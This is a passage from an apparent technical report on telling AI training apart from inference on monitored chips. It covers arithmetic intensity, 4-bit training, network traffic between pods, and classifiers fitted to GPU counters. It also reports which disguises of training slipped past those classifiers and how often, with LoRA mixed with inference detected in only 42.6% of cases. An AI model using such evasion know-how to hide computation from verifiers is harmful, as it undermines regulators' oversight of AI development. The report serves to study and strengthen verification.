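Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3%) fell inside the training range. An image classifier uses the same weights for every image in a batch, so larger batches give it more arithmetic per byte. A transformer for images splits each image into patches and processes them in parallel, much as a language model processes a prompt, so it can reach the range with a single image. Decode stayed outside the range because the chip has to keep reading the KV cache. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a fixed rule based on the roofline cannot detect training, and that a detector also needs to track how the readings change over time.

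The 35.3% is not a false-alarm rate for real serving, because Rahman and Tajdari built the set from corner cases, configurations likely to be confused with training, and 115 of the 286 were prefill. If they had included 300 decode configurations instead of 30, and all the extra ones had fallen outside the range, the share would have been 101 out of 556, or 18%. The rate on a real server would depend on how much time its chips spend on each kind of work, which the sweep did not measure. The language models were also small and old by current standards.

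Prefill could be harder to tell from training in datacentres that run prefill and decode on separate chips. Separating them lets operators optimise each, and Nvidia's guide describes this as an effective strategy for some models and traffic patterns. A chip that does only prefill would have high arithmetic intensity for as long as prompts kept arriving, without the drops that decode causes. A verifier using arithmetic intensity alone would probably flag many of these chips, but it would be easy to clear the decode chips.

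### Low-precision training

The number format also once looked like a useful clue. A finished model tolerates rounding quite well, and developers have long quantized models, converting them to 8 or even 4 bits before serving them to save memory and time. Training is more sensitive because rounding errors in the gradients can build up over many steps if they tend to go in the same direction. A chip doing most of its arithmetic in 8 bits was therefore more likely to be serving a model than training one.

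That is no longer a safe assumption. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes 8-bit training as widely adopted and reports training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and a version trained in 8 bits scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit version's for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% at the end.

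The 4-bit numbers in this format can take only the values 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that adjusts its range. To keep rounding errors from building up, the recipe rounds gradients at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, it rounds 2.25 to 3 a quarter of the time and to 2 otherwise. It also keeps about 15% of the network in higher precision.

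Ordinary serving has no gradients to round, so this random rounding could help a verifier identify training, but training recipes change quickly. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) obtained a smaller loss with a recipe that handles gradients differently, using random rotations and a correction to the scale of each group. They trained a model with 8 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion on a trillion tokens each, and the losses ended less than 1.2% and 0.81% above those of 16-bit training. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

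These models are small compared with frontier models, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in formats that its newest chips run fast. Still, given these results, heavy use of 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic no longer implies that a chip is serving. The backward pass also runs at low precision, because both recipes use 4-bit inputs for all three multiplications in most layers. Nvidia's 2025 recipe keeps the master copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state at 32 bits, but telling these apart from the other contents of memory would require the kind of detailed monitoring that is lacking, as the previous section explained.

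### What quantization does to intensity

Quantization also makes an arithmetic-intensity threshold harder to set. Halving the size of each number halves the bytes moved for the same number of operations, so the intensity doubles. But the chip also multiplies smaller numbers faster, which raises its balance point. The table gives figures for a standard H100, based on Nvidia's data sheet. The balance points use half of each listed speed, because Nvidia's speeds for these formats assume that half the numbers are zero and can be skipped.

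| Number format | Balance point of the H100 | Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | Decoding one sequence, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (Nvidia's TF32) | 148 | 683 | 0.5 |
| 16-bit | 295 | 1,365 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 591 | 2,731 | 2 |

In every row, the matrix multiplication's intensity is about 4.6 times the balance point, though the intensity itself quadruples from the top row to the bottom. A training range set from 32-bit runs, like the one in the sweep, would therefore be wrong for 8-bit training. A verifier could widen the range to cover every format, but more inference would then fall into it. Dividing the intensity by the balance point would correct for the format, but prefill and training would still coincide.

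Quantizing only the weights raises the intensity but leaves the balance point where it was. A chip can use its faster 8-bit arithmetic only if the weights and activations are both in 8 bits, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so it converts 8-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying them by 16-bit activations. *All About Rooflines* calculates that on one of Google's chips, quantizing the weights alone cuts the number of tokens needed to reach the balance point from 240 to 120. If the activations are also in 8 bits, the number stays close to 240.

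Operators have commercial reasons to raise the arithmetic intensity of decode, because memory limits its speed. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Aware Quantization* (2025) proposes choosing a number format for each layer specifically to raise intensity. Yuan and colleagues describe a way to compress the KV cache to 2 bits, which in the 7-billion-weight example would raise the ceiling on decode from about 7.5 operations per byte to about 60. That is still well below the balance point, but honest serving is moving closer to the training range for reasons unrelated to evading a verifier.

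The earlier limit on hidden training assumes that serving and training use the same number format, so that enough unexplained energy to serve 300 million tokens would cover training on about 100 million. Nvidia's GB200 chips, however, multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If an operator serves in 16 bits and trains in 4, with 15% of the network left in 16, a training token takes 3 × (0.85/4 + 0.15), or about 1.1, times as long as a 16-bit forward pass. If energy falls in proportion to time, the same unexplained energy would cover about 275 million training tokens. A verifier who wants a safe limit should assume the format that uses the least energy among those in which developers are known to have trained a model.

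### Custom kernels

A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. Most AI developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into standard operations and calls a ready-made kernel for each. Developers can also write kernels by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, usually for speed. Nvidia's guide explains how strongly throughput depends on details such as whether a matrix divides evenly into the tiles the chip processes.

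Some indicators of training follow from the algorithm itself, but others depend on how standard software implements it. Custom kernels matter to a verifier because they can change the second kind.

| Indicator | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Extra matrix multiplications for the backward pass | The algorithm |
| New values written over the trained weights | The algorithm |
| 16 bytes of memory per weight | A common recipe: Adam with 16-bit passes and a 32-bit master copy |
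| A distinct pause in tensor work during the optimizer update | The order in which standard software runs the step |
| The way memory use rises and levels off at the start of a run | How the software allocates memory |
| Arithmetic intensity | The sizes of the tables, but also the batch, the tiles and the number format |
| Random rounding of gradients | One family of low-precision recipes |

The two indicators that depend on the algorithm are also the hardest to measure, as the previous section showed. Detectors instead use readings such as the rhythm of power and memory use, which depend at least partly on the software. A custom kernel cannot remove the computation that training needs, but it may produce a pattern that a detector fitted to standard software does not recognise.

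Nobody knows how much custom CUDA kernels would lower detection rates. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguised training in PyTorch, at the framework level. They say that they did not test custom CUDA kernels and that an operator with access to them could change how individual kernels behave. Their detection rates are therefore results for PyTorch programs.

The gap also matters for operators who aren't trying to evade detection. Large developers probably write many of their own kernels, because a small gain in speed saves a lot of money across thousands of chips. A detector fitted only to PyTorch recordings might miss their training or mistake their inference for training. To test this, researchers would need recordings from the software these companies run.

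## Traffic between chips: gradient exchange and serving traffic

A training run on many chips has to move data between them, however the operator writes its kernels. Chips inside a server usually exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, and servers exchange it over a network of cables and switches. A verifier could watch the network without access to the chips. But chips that serve a large model together also exchange data constantly, so the verifier needs to know how training and serving traffic differ.

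### How developers divide the work

In *data parallelism*, every chip has a full copy of the model and trains on a different share of the text. The chips add up their gradients with an all-reduce, often arranged as a ring. Suppose eight chips train a model with 7 billion weights, which has 14 GB of gradients at 16 bits. Each chip splits its gradients into eight pieces of 1.75 GB. In the first seven rounds, called a reduce-scatter, every chip sends a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each chip then holds the complete sum for one piece. In seven more rounds, called an all-gather, the chips pass the finished pieces around until each has all eight. Each chip sends 14 pieces, or 24.5 GB, in every training step.

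In *sharded training*, each chip stores an eighth of the weights, gradients and optimizer state instead of a full copy, which cuts the memory needed per chip from 112 GB to 14 GB. The chips use an all-gather to assemble each layer's weights shortly before they need them, usually once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then adds up the gradients and leaves each chip with the sums for the eighth it stores. Each of the three exchanges sends 12.25 GB per chip, for a total of 36.75 GB per step, 1.5 times as much as the ring all-reduce.

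*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer's weights across chips. Each chip multiplies by its own part, and the chips combine their partial results with an all-reduce, typically twice per layer. The backward pass needs the same number of exchanges.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. Each chip passes its activations to the next one, and in the backward pass the gradients travel the other way. For a model of width 4,096, each boundary between chips carries about 8 kilobytes (KB) per token in each direction.

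Large runs combine these methods. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server because it needs so much traffic, while data and pipeline parallelism also run between servers.

### Volumes for a 7-billion-weight model

Inference has no gradients to exchange, but chips still exchange data when operators use tensor or pipeline parallelism to serve models that are too large or too slow on one chip. If eight chips serve Llama-2-7B with tensor parallelism, two all-reduces in each of 32 layers, at a width of 4,096, combine 262,144 numbers per token, or about 0.5 MB at 16 bits each. The table compares this with training. Its last column assumes a ring all-reduce, in which each chip sends 1.75 times the amount of data being combined.

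| Work on eight chips | Data combined | Sent by each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, one token for each of 64 conversations | 34 MB | 59 MB |
| One training step, data parallelism | 14 GB | 24.5 GB |
| Prefill of 64 prompts of 4,096 tokens | 137 GB | 241 GB |
| One training step on 64 texts of 4,096 tokens, tensor parallelism | 275 GB | 481 GB |

The gradient exchange is about 400 times as large as the exchange for a decode step, but a tenth as large as the exchange for the prefill. A prefill of about 27,000 tokens, or six to seven of these prompts, is enough to match the gradient exchange. A verifier therefore cannot identify training by traffic volume alone.

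A threshold on traffic per second would also flag the busy server before the training run. If H100s run at half their peak speed and the exchanges take no extra time, the prefill lasts about 0.9 seconds and each chip sends about 260 GB a second. A data-parallel training step on one 4,096-token text per chip lasts about 0.35 seconds, so each chip sends about 70 GB a second. With more text per step, that rate falls further because the gradients stay at 14 GB.

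Comparing traffic with arithmetic would not help either. With tensor parallelism, training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as prefilling it but only twice as much traffic, so a training run sends fewer bytes per operation.

### Timing and direction

In data-parallel training, the chips work separately for most of a step and then exchange gradients, so the traffic comes in bursts that repeat every step. Developers often start sending gradients while the backward pass is still running, which blurs the start of each burst. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) describes training exchanges as symmetrical and synchronous, meaning that every participating machine sends the same amount of data and all of them start at about the same time.

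Tensor-parallel serving is also symmetrical and synchronous because it uses the same all-reduce, but its traffic is usually less regular. A forward pass through Llama-2-7B includes 64 exchanges, each combining about 0.5 MB in the table's decode example and about 2.1 GB in the prefill example. These sizes change with the number of customers and the length of their prompts, whereas a training run usually repeats the same sizes for weeks. Regular traffic alone is still weak evidence of training, because a server processing a queue of similar documents overnight could be nearly as regular.

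The direction of traffic is probably more informative when the operator uses pipeline parallelism. A training run sends as much data backward through the pipeline as forward. For each token, an inference server sends 8 KB of activations forward and returns only the chosen token, about two bytes, to the first chip. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a detector can use this difference.

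### Traffic between pods

Traffic volume distinguishes training from inference better further from the chips. Scher and Thiergart worked through the case of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly in pods (tightly connected groups) of 128 H100s. Each pod held one copy of the model, so the pods had to exchange about 810 GB of gradients in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second. A pod that serves the model only has to receive prompts and return answers. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it could read 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each, or 85 KB a second. The training rate is about 1.5 million times higher.

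Scher and Thiergart proposed using this gap to prevent large training runs rather than detect them. Special network equipment would limit each pod to one megabit (125 KB) a second in each direction, and inspectors and cameras would check that the limit stayed in place. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so a physical switch would restore full bandwidth from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours. They present these numbers as illustrations, partly because they extrapolated the serving speed from a test on 16 chips.

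Two developments narrow the gap. One is running prefill and decode on separate machines, which requires the prefill machine to send each conversation's KV cache to the decode machine. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per token, so the cache for one token takes up about 0.5 MB at 16 bits, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. A pod that prefilled 40,000 tokens a second and sent the caches to another pod would send about 21 GB a second.

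The other development is training that synchronises rarely, in which each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their changes. Researchers developed these methods to train one model at several sites with slow connections between them. Scher and Thiergart roughly approximated the methods available when they wrote by assuming that pods exchange data a hundredth as often and send a hundredth as much each time. This would reduce the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B to 13.1 MB a second. They call this adjustment a large source of error, and it does not allow for better methods in future.

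| Traffic of one 128-chip pod, Llama 3.1 405B | Rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Training, gradients exchanged at every step | 131 GB/s | Both ways equally |
| Prefill, with caches sent to another pod | 21 GB/s | Almost all outward |
| Training that synchronises rarely | 13.1 MB/s | Both ways equally |
| Serving, tokens only | 85 KB/s | Mostly inward during prefill |

A pod that sends caches therefore produces about 1,600 times as much traffic as one training with rare synchronisation. A verifier would need to look at the direction of traffic to tell them apart, since caches go from the prefill machine to the decode machine and gradients go both ways. This test is also imperfect, because some servers store caches elsewhere and fetch them back when a conversation resumes, so their traffic can go both ways too. A bandwidth limit of 125 KB a second would rule out cache transfers, because one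 token's cache would take about four seconds to send, and operators would have to keep prefill and decode in the same pod.

Training that synchronises rarely is harder to recognise from outside a pod, but it still looks like ordinary training inside. The 128 chips in a pod exchange data at every step, and only the traffic between pods becomes smaller and much less frequent. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical run synchronises every 620 seconds, so a detection window of up to 60 seconds is too short to contain a full cycle of traffic between pods.

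### Recognising work from network records

Among published experiments, Jiang and colleagues' comes closest to testing whether network traffic reveals what chips are doing. They built their system to find faults on a platform that rents GPUs to hundreds of internal users and partner organisations for training. The provider can't see its customers' code or settings, but its switches copy traffic records to a separate server. Each record gives the start time, source, destination, size and duration of a flow, a transfer from one chip to another.

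To identify jobs, the system first puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group, since chips in different jobs don't need to communicate. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so the system then uses a map of the datacentre to merge groups that occupy exactly the same servers. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, one minute of records was enough to identify 19 training jobs, which the researchers checked with the users who ran them.

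Next, the system classifies the traffic between each pair of chips. Gaps between flows are much longer from one training step to the next than within a step, so a statistical test for sudden changes in gap length can find where each step begins. The system then counts the different flow sizes within each step. Pipeline traffic consists of flows of a single size, while gradient exchanges are large and usually break up into flows of several sizes. If chip A exchanges gradients with chip B, and B with C, the system treats A and C as part of the same exchange and corrects any pair labelled differently.

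Jiang and colleagues tested this on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs whose settings they knew. With one minute of records, the system labelled 96% of pairs correctly before the correction and 100% after it. For another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline of training steps differed from the software's logs by less than 0.3%.

These results show that switch records can reveal the structure of a large training job in detail without the customer's help. They do not show that the records distinguish training from inference, because the platform was for training and the tests included no inference. The system is also designed to find where steps begin, on the assumption that they exist. Pipeline serving traffic might look like training without the gradient exchange, but tensor-parallel serving across several servers would, like training, produce large, repeated exchanges within a fixed group. The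 tests also included no jobs disguised to avoid detection.

*NVBleed* (2025) shows that NVLink connections inside a server leak information about the program using them, through performance counters and small delays caused by competing traffic. This information was enough to identify eight scientific programs and ten deep-learning models. All the models were being trained, so the experiment doesn't compare training with inference, but it suggests that NVLink traffic carries enough detail to be worth testing as a way to tell the two apart.

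### Disguised training on several chips

Rahman and Tajdari compared training with inference on several chips, but used the chips' own counters rather than the traffic between them. They rented servers with up to eight datacentre GPUs, including A100s, H200s and B200s. Their ordinary workloads included 152 runs of sharded training on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and 72 runs of data-parallel training. They also tested four families of disguised data-parallel training: learning while serving, accumulating gradients, mixing training with inference, and staggering that mixture across chips.

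A classifier fitted only to undisguised work detected 72% to 100% of the disguised training, depending on the variant. After Rahman and Tajdari added disguised training to the fitting data, the classifier detected 99.6% of the mixed training and 100% of the other three families in held-out tests. The average for 14 single-chip disguises was about 94%. Rahman and Tajdari argue that diluting a frontier run with other work would cost too much to be practical, but for these four families they report only detection rates, not measurements of slowdown.

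The held-out test was easier than it sounds because the four families comprise only six variants, all closely related. When the researchers left out the staggered mixture, for example, the classifier had still trained on the unstaggered one and on a single-chip version of the same disguise. An operator with a very different disguise might be harder to detect. All the tests also ran on single servers, so they included none of the traffic between servers that a frontier run depends on. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication, but they did not test this.

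The paper attributes the high rates partly to NVLink, saying that the classifier learned to recognise the all-gather and reduce-scatter traffic of sharded training and used this to detect disguised runs. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic. The two traffic counters cover PCIe, which connects a chip to its host computer, and the paper lists NVLink throughput among the signals that a fuller monitor could add.

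If the classifier recognizes these exchanges, it must therefore do so indirectly. Chips that wait for data from one another do less arithmetic, so their power draw and utilization fall for a moment, and the classifier may have learned the pattern of these dips. Readings taken once a second would catch them only roughly. *NVBleed* reports that an A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB a second each, which should let it send about 300 GB a second while receiving at the same rate. At that speed, the 24.5 GB exchange for a 7-billion-weight model takes about 80 milliseconds. Rahman and Tajdari could test their explanation by recording NVLink throughput alongside the other counters and checking whether it improves detection.

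### Proposals for monitoring the links

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a classifier could identify frontier training partly from communication patterns that match the different forms of parallelism. The measurements could come from the chips or from network switches. The paper leaves open which measurements would work best and how well they would resist manipulation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also lists traffic between accelerators as a possible data source for a monitoring device.

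O'Gara and colleagues also want a verifier to be able to check how many chips are connected. In one version, the manufacturer or operator assembles chips into a fixed pod with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. In another, each chip has a cryptographic identity and blocks communication with more than a set number of others, and only a regulator or another trusted body can raise the limit. Both versions aim to make large runs impractical, so the verifier does not need to recognise training.

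No single component has complete information, though. A switch or network card has data only on the devices directly connected to it, and a server's processor has data only on its own connections. Cluster management software has much more complete information, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it when the operator has a reason to tamper with it. They also expect decentralised training to make it harder to tell how many chips are working on one model, particularly if the chips are in different countries.

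Baker and colleagues would record the data itself. They consider it very difficult to tap each chip, because the tap would have to intercept terabytes a second on either NVLink, which is proprietary, or the connection to memory, which manufacturers package together with the chip. Taps between servers would handle about 100 GB a second and use more open and modular equipment, but they would miss traffic inside a server. At 100 GB a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to store random samples or process the data as it arrives.

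The logs would include the programs sent to the chips and the numbers the chips exchange, so in principle they could show directly whether a chip was training. But Baker and colleagues describe the central step of checking that the chips ran the declared code and nothing else as an unsolved problem. The taps would also be useless if the traffic were encrypted and the operator did not share the keys. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting the links between chips, because whoever controls the keys can limit which chips work together. Encryption would interfere less with a method like that of Jiang and colleagues, which uses only the size, timing and endpoints of each flow.

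*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the connections between a datacentre and the outside world, not the links between chips. A device would hash everything that enters or leaves. The operator would keep the original data, and the verifier could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

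This design aims to make it infeasible for the operator to get the results of a hidden training run out unnoticed through the site's outside connections, and it depends on physical monitoring of the site to make sure there are no other connections. It would not detect the run in progress, since a run produces little outside traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They say that taps on the traffic inside the datacentre could capture the data used in the computation directly, but they leave those taps to a forthcoming paper.

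## Classifiers trained on the chip's own counters

A verifier who cannot tap the network can still use the readings that every recent Nvidia chip takes of itself. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published an experiment testing how well these readings distinguish training from other work. Rahman is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the 2025 draft treaty, and Tajdari is at the University of Virginia. They recorded the readings during many kinds of work, fitted a classifier to them, and spent five rounds trying to disguise training from it.

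### The recordings

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a datacentre chip with 192 GB. They read the nine NVML counters once a second throughout.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, GPT-2, LoRA, models of 7 to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
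| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, plus image and speech models |
| Non-AI work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips |

The recordings add up to about 117 hours of chip time, or five minutes per job. Start-up, which some of the classifier's features measure, therefore takes up a much larger share of each recording than of a run lasting months. The experiment doesn't show how well the classifier would work weeks into a run.

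The paper's counts of distinct workloads don't agree. The text gives 93 training, 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads, which makes 152. A table gives 16 non-AI workloads, which makes 149, and elsewhere the total is 162. The error probably matters little, because the main results depend on the numbers of runs, which do add up. But it leaves some doubt about how many kinds of permitted work the classifier had to tell apart from training.

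To check the power counter, Rahman and Tajdari also plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's during 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the power at the wall was about 0.97 times the chip's reading plus 76 watts for the rest of the computer. A slope close to 1 suggests that the counter follows the chip's real power use, at least on that machine and when nobody has interfered with it.

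### Rhythm and shape

The classifier reduces each window of readings, usually 30 seconds long, to 166 numbers, or features. Of these, 117 are summary statistics, 13 for each of the nine counters, such as the average, maximum, minimum and spread. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, or how closely a series of readings matches a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds. The rest include the slope of memory use, the ratio of power to utilization, and the share of time the chip was idle.

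Suppose a training job repeatedly draws 600 watts for four seconds and then 400 watts for one. Over a 30-second window with one reading per second, the average is 560 watts and the standard deviation is 80, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 0.14. Shifting the readings by five seconds lines the dips up again, so the autocorrelation at five seconds is high. Now suppose an inference server also has 24 readings of 600 watts and six of 400, but the dips come at irregular times, when the request queue is empty. The average and standard deviation are the same, but the autocorrelation at five seconds is usually close to zero.

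If a smaller chip ran the same training job at half the power, every level would halve, but the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation would stay the same. A verifier who ignores levels may therefore be able to use one classifier on many chips. Levels also depend on factors unrelated to training, such as the size of the model and how many customers a server has. Rhythm and shape relate more directly to the work, because a training job usually repeats the same step on batches of the same size, whereas a server's load depends on its users' requests.

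One-second readings are too slow to record this rhythm, because they cannot capture any pattern that repeats more than once every two seconds, and large runs typically take about one step a second. If a step took exactly one second, each reading would fall at the same point in the step and the power would look steady. If it took 0.9 seconds, the readings would drift through the step and show a false rhythm that repeats every nine seconds. A counter that averages power over each second would instead smooth out most of the ripple. Rahman and Tajdari list faster sampling as future work.

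Another feature measures how regularly power rises and falls over an epoch, one complete pass through the training data. Some of these jobs use small datasets, so an epoch can be short. Pretraining a large language model may involve going through most of the data only once or a few times, so a 30-second window would not capture this pattern.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, provides separate evidence that the shape of a power trace can distinguish training from inference. The researchers recorded power on a single GPU at high frequency and fitted a verifier only to training runs of Llama models. The verifier scores a new recording by its distance from those runs, so it needs no examples of inference. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama runs, and inference was further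 away. However, training runs of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were also further away, and those of BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. Such a verifier might suit a rule about large language models, but it would miss other training.

### A forest in two stages

Rahman and Tajdari use a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount, that ends in a label. Each of the forest's 400 trees is fitted to a different random sample of the windows and can use only a dozen or so randomly chosen features at each test. Averaging the trees' outputs gives an estimated probability that a window shows training, and because the trees differ, their mistakes tend to cancel out.

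Rahman and Tajdari tried three other methods on the same features. XGBoost, a related tree-based method, did almost as well, with 98.14% accuracy against 98.21%. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8%. This suggests that the meaning of one reading depends on the others. For example, large swings in power might point to training if memory use is flat and to inference if it is growing.

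In the version meant for deployment, one forest first uses all 166 features to detect whether a window shows AI work. A second forest then separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari used two stages to avoid a flaw in classifiers that choose among all three labels at once. Such a classifier might give a window a 30% chance of being training, 30% inference and 40% something else, and label it as non-AI work even though AI work is more likely.

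The first stage still relies on levels, particularly peak memory use and power. An operator who could make training look like rendering or scientific computing by those measures would get past the first forest, and the window would never reach the second. The paper gives no separate scores for the two stages and doesn't make clear whether its main accuracy figure comes from the two-stage version or from a single forest with every feature.

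### Accuracy on known and unknown work

The main result is an accuracy of 98.2%, with a margin of 0.84 points. The classifier detected 98.9% of training windows and raised false alarms on 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had been fitted to. But it would usually have seen other runs of the same workload, because they ran each workload about nine times on average.

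Other tests left out more.

| Test | What the classifier had not seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, in five groups | The run | 98.2% |
| Undisguised work on chips it knew | The run | 100% |
| Undisguised work, leaving out one workload at a time | The workload | 97.6% on average |
| Leaving out one chip model at a time | The chip model | 99.4% or better |

Rahman and Tajdari's test for the 98.2% figure must have included most of the disguised runs, as their abstract implies by referring to the whole corpus. The test used 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless present the figure as a baseline for undisguised work, and a blog post, *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, treats it the same way. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite the experiment as evidence that the counters work when the operator isn't trying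 to deceive anyone. For an honest operator whose work resembles the recordings, the 97.6% is probably the more useful figure, since a real datacentre will run workloads that weren't in the classifier's training data.

The 3.06% false-alarm rate is even less certain. Real servers answer many users at once, and Rahman and Tajdari list multi-user serving among the gaps in their recordings, along with data processing and predictive analytics. A server handling dozens of conversations may draw fairly constant power because the ups and downs of individual conversations average out. That might make it look more like training than a single test program does, so the false-alarm rate could be different for the most commercially important kind of inference.

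Shortening the window reduced accuracy only slightly. It was 98.15% at five seconds, 98.81% at ten, and between 98.2% and 99.0% from fifteen seconds upward. A five-second window holds only five readings of each counter, too few to calculate an autocorrelation at lags of five seconds or longer, so rhythm cannot explain all of the classifier's success. Much of it must come from the size of short fluctuations, relationships between counters, and perhaps absolute levels, if the tested version included them.

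### Transfer to other chips

A regulator will sometimes meet a chip model whose counters nobody has recorded yet. To see how the classifier would handle one, Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. It made no errors on eight of the nine. On the B200, its accuracy was 99.4% according to the paper's text and 99.8% according to a table.

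Oddly, a classifier trained on the laptop chip's own recordings scored 95.1% on other runs from that chip, while one that had never seen the chip scored 100%. The latter classifier had far more training data, which may explain part of the difference. The leave-one-out test also appears to have covered only undisguised work, though the paper doesn't say so directly.

Classifiers trained on data from a single chip model transferred less well. Those trained on one datacentre chip usually scored above 90% on another, but those trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on datacentre chips. A regulator would therefore want recordings from several datacentre chip models, which should not be hard to collect.

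Nvidia released all nine chips in 2020 or later, and several are closely related, such as two versions of the A100 and two of the H100. Leaving out one version while keeping the other is a fairly easy test. The experiment included no chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, for which a verifier would first have to find equivalent counters.

Scale is another gap, since no job used more than eight chips. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* points out that frontier companies probably won't label their recordings of large runs for outsiders, and that independent researchers, who can label their own recordings, have no large runs. The post suggests that publicly funded projects could supply labeled recordings of large runs. Its example is Apertus, an open Swiss model developed on a cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Recordings from such a run would show whether a classifier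 fitted to five-minute jobs still works at that scale.

### Disguised training

In each of the five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises against the current classifier, then fitted a new version to recordings that included them. The first round's disguises manipulated utilization, the second's reduced memory use and imitated non-AI work, the third's mixed training with inference, the fourth's combined these methods, and the fifth's were designed with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. The table gives detection rates for single-chip disguises.

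| Round | Classifier fitted only to undisguised work | Previous round's classifier | New classifier, disguise included in fitting | New classifier, disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | not applicable | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | not tested | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

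A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads was poor at detecting disguised ones, and it missed one disguise in the second round completely. The perfect scores in the fourth column are for disguises that were in the classifier's training data. The last column shows the held-out test, which is closest to a verifier's real situation.

The classifier detected an average of 95.2% of training in the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% when the two families designed with it were included. Both averages weight every family equally, although ten of the 20 families contain a single variant and one contains eleven. They also include the four multi-chip families, which the classifier detected almost every time. The detection rate was below 90% for five families.

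| Family | Variants | Detection rate in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated utilization (round 1) | 1 | 59.1% |
| Manipulated utilization (round 2) | 1 | 80.4% |
| Training mixed with inference (round 3) | 4 | 87.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, classifier known (round 5) | 8 | 87.4% |
| LoRA, classifier known (round 5) | 3 | 42.6% |

An operator hiding training will look for the most effective disguise, so the bottom of this table matters more to a verifier than the average. An operator who could test disguises against a copy of the classifier might do as well as the LoRA family. Without a copy, the operator would have to guess, though the weakest family from the first round shows that a guess can also succeed. Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That comparison may be too reassuring,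 because they have also published their source code and invited attacks on the classifier. A regulator would need to keep its own version secret or assume that operators have it.

The poor result for LoRA fits what Gargiulo and Kulp say about mixing LoRA with inference. The small updates are hard to find in a window that is mostly inference, but training this way is slower.

How much slower is unclear, because the paper gives no measured slowdowns. In the third round's heaviest mixture of training and inference, the chip ran 20 batches of inference for each batch of training. If the batches were equal in size and training took three times as much computation per token, training would get roughly 13% (3/23) of the chip's work, and a run would need nearly eight times as many chip-hours. The operator would need fewer extra chip-hours if the inference served paying customers, since it would have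 run that inference anyway. Another family left the chip idle for up to 95% of the time, which would require up to 20 times as many chips. The classifier still detected 97.6% of that family on average.

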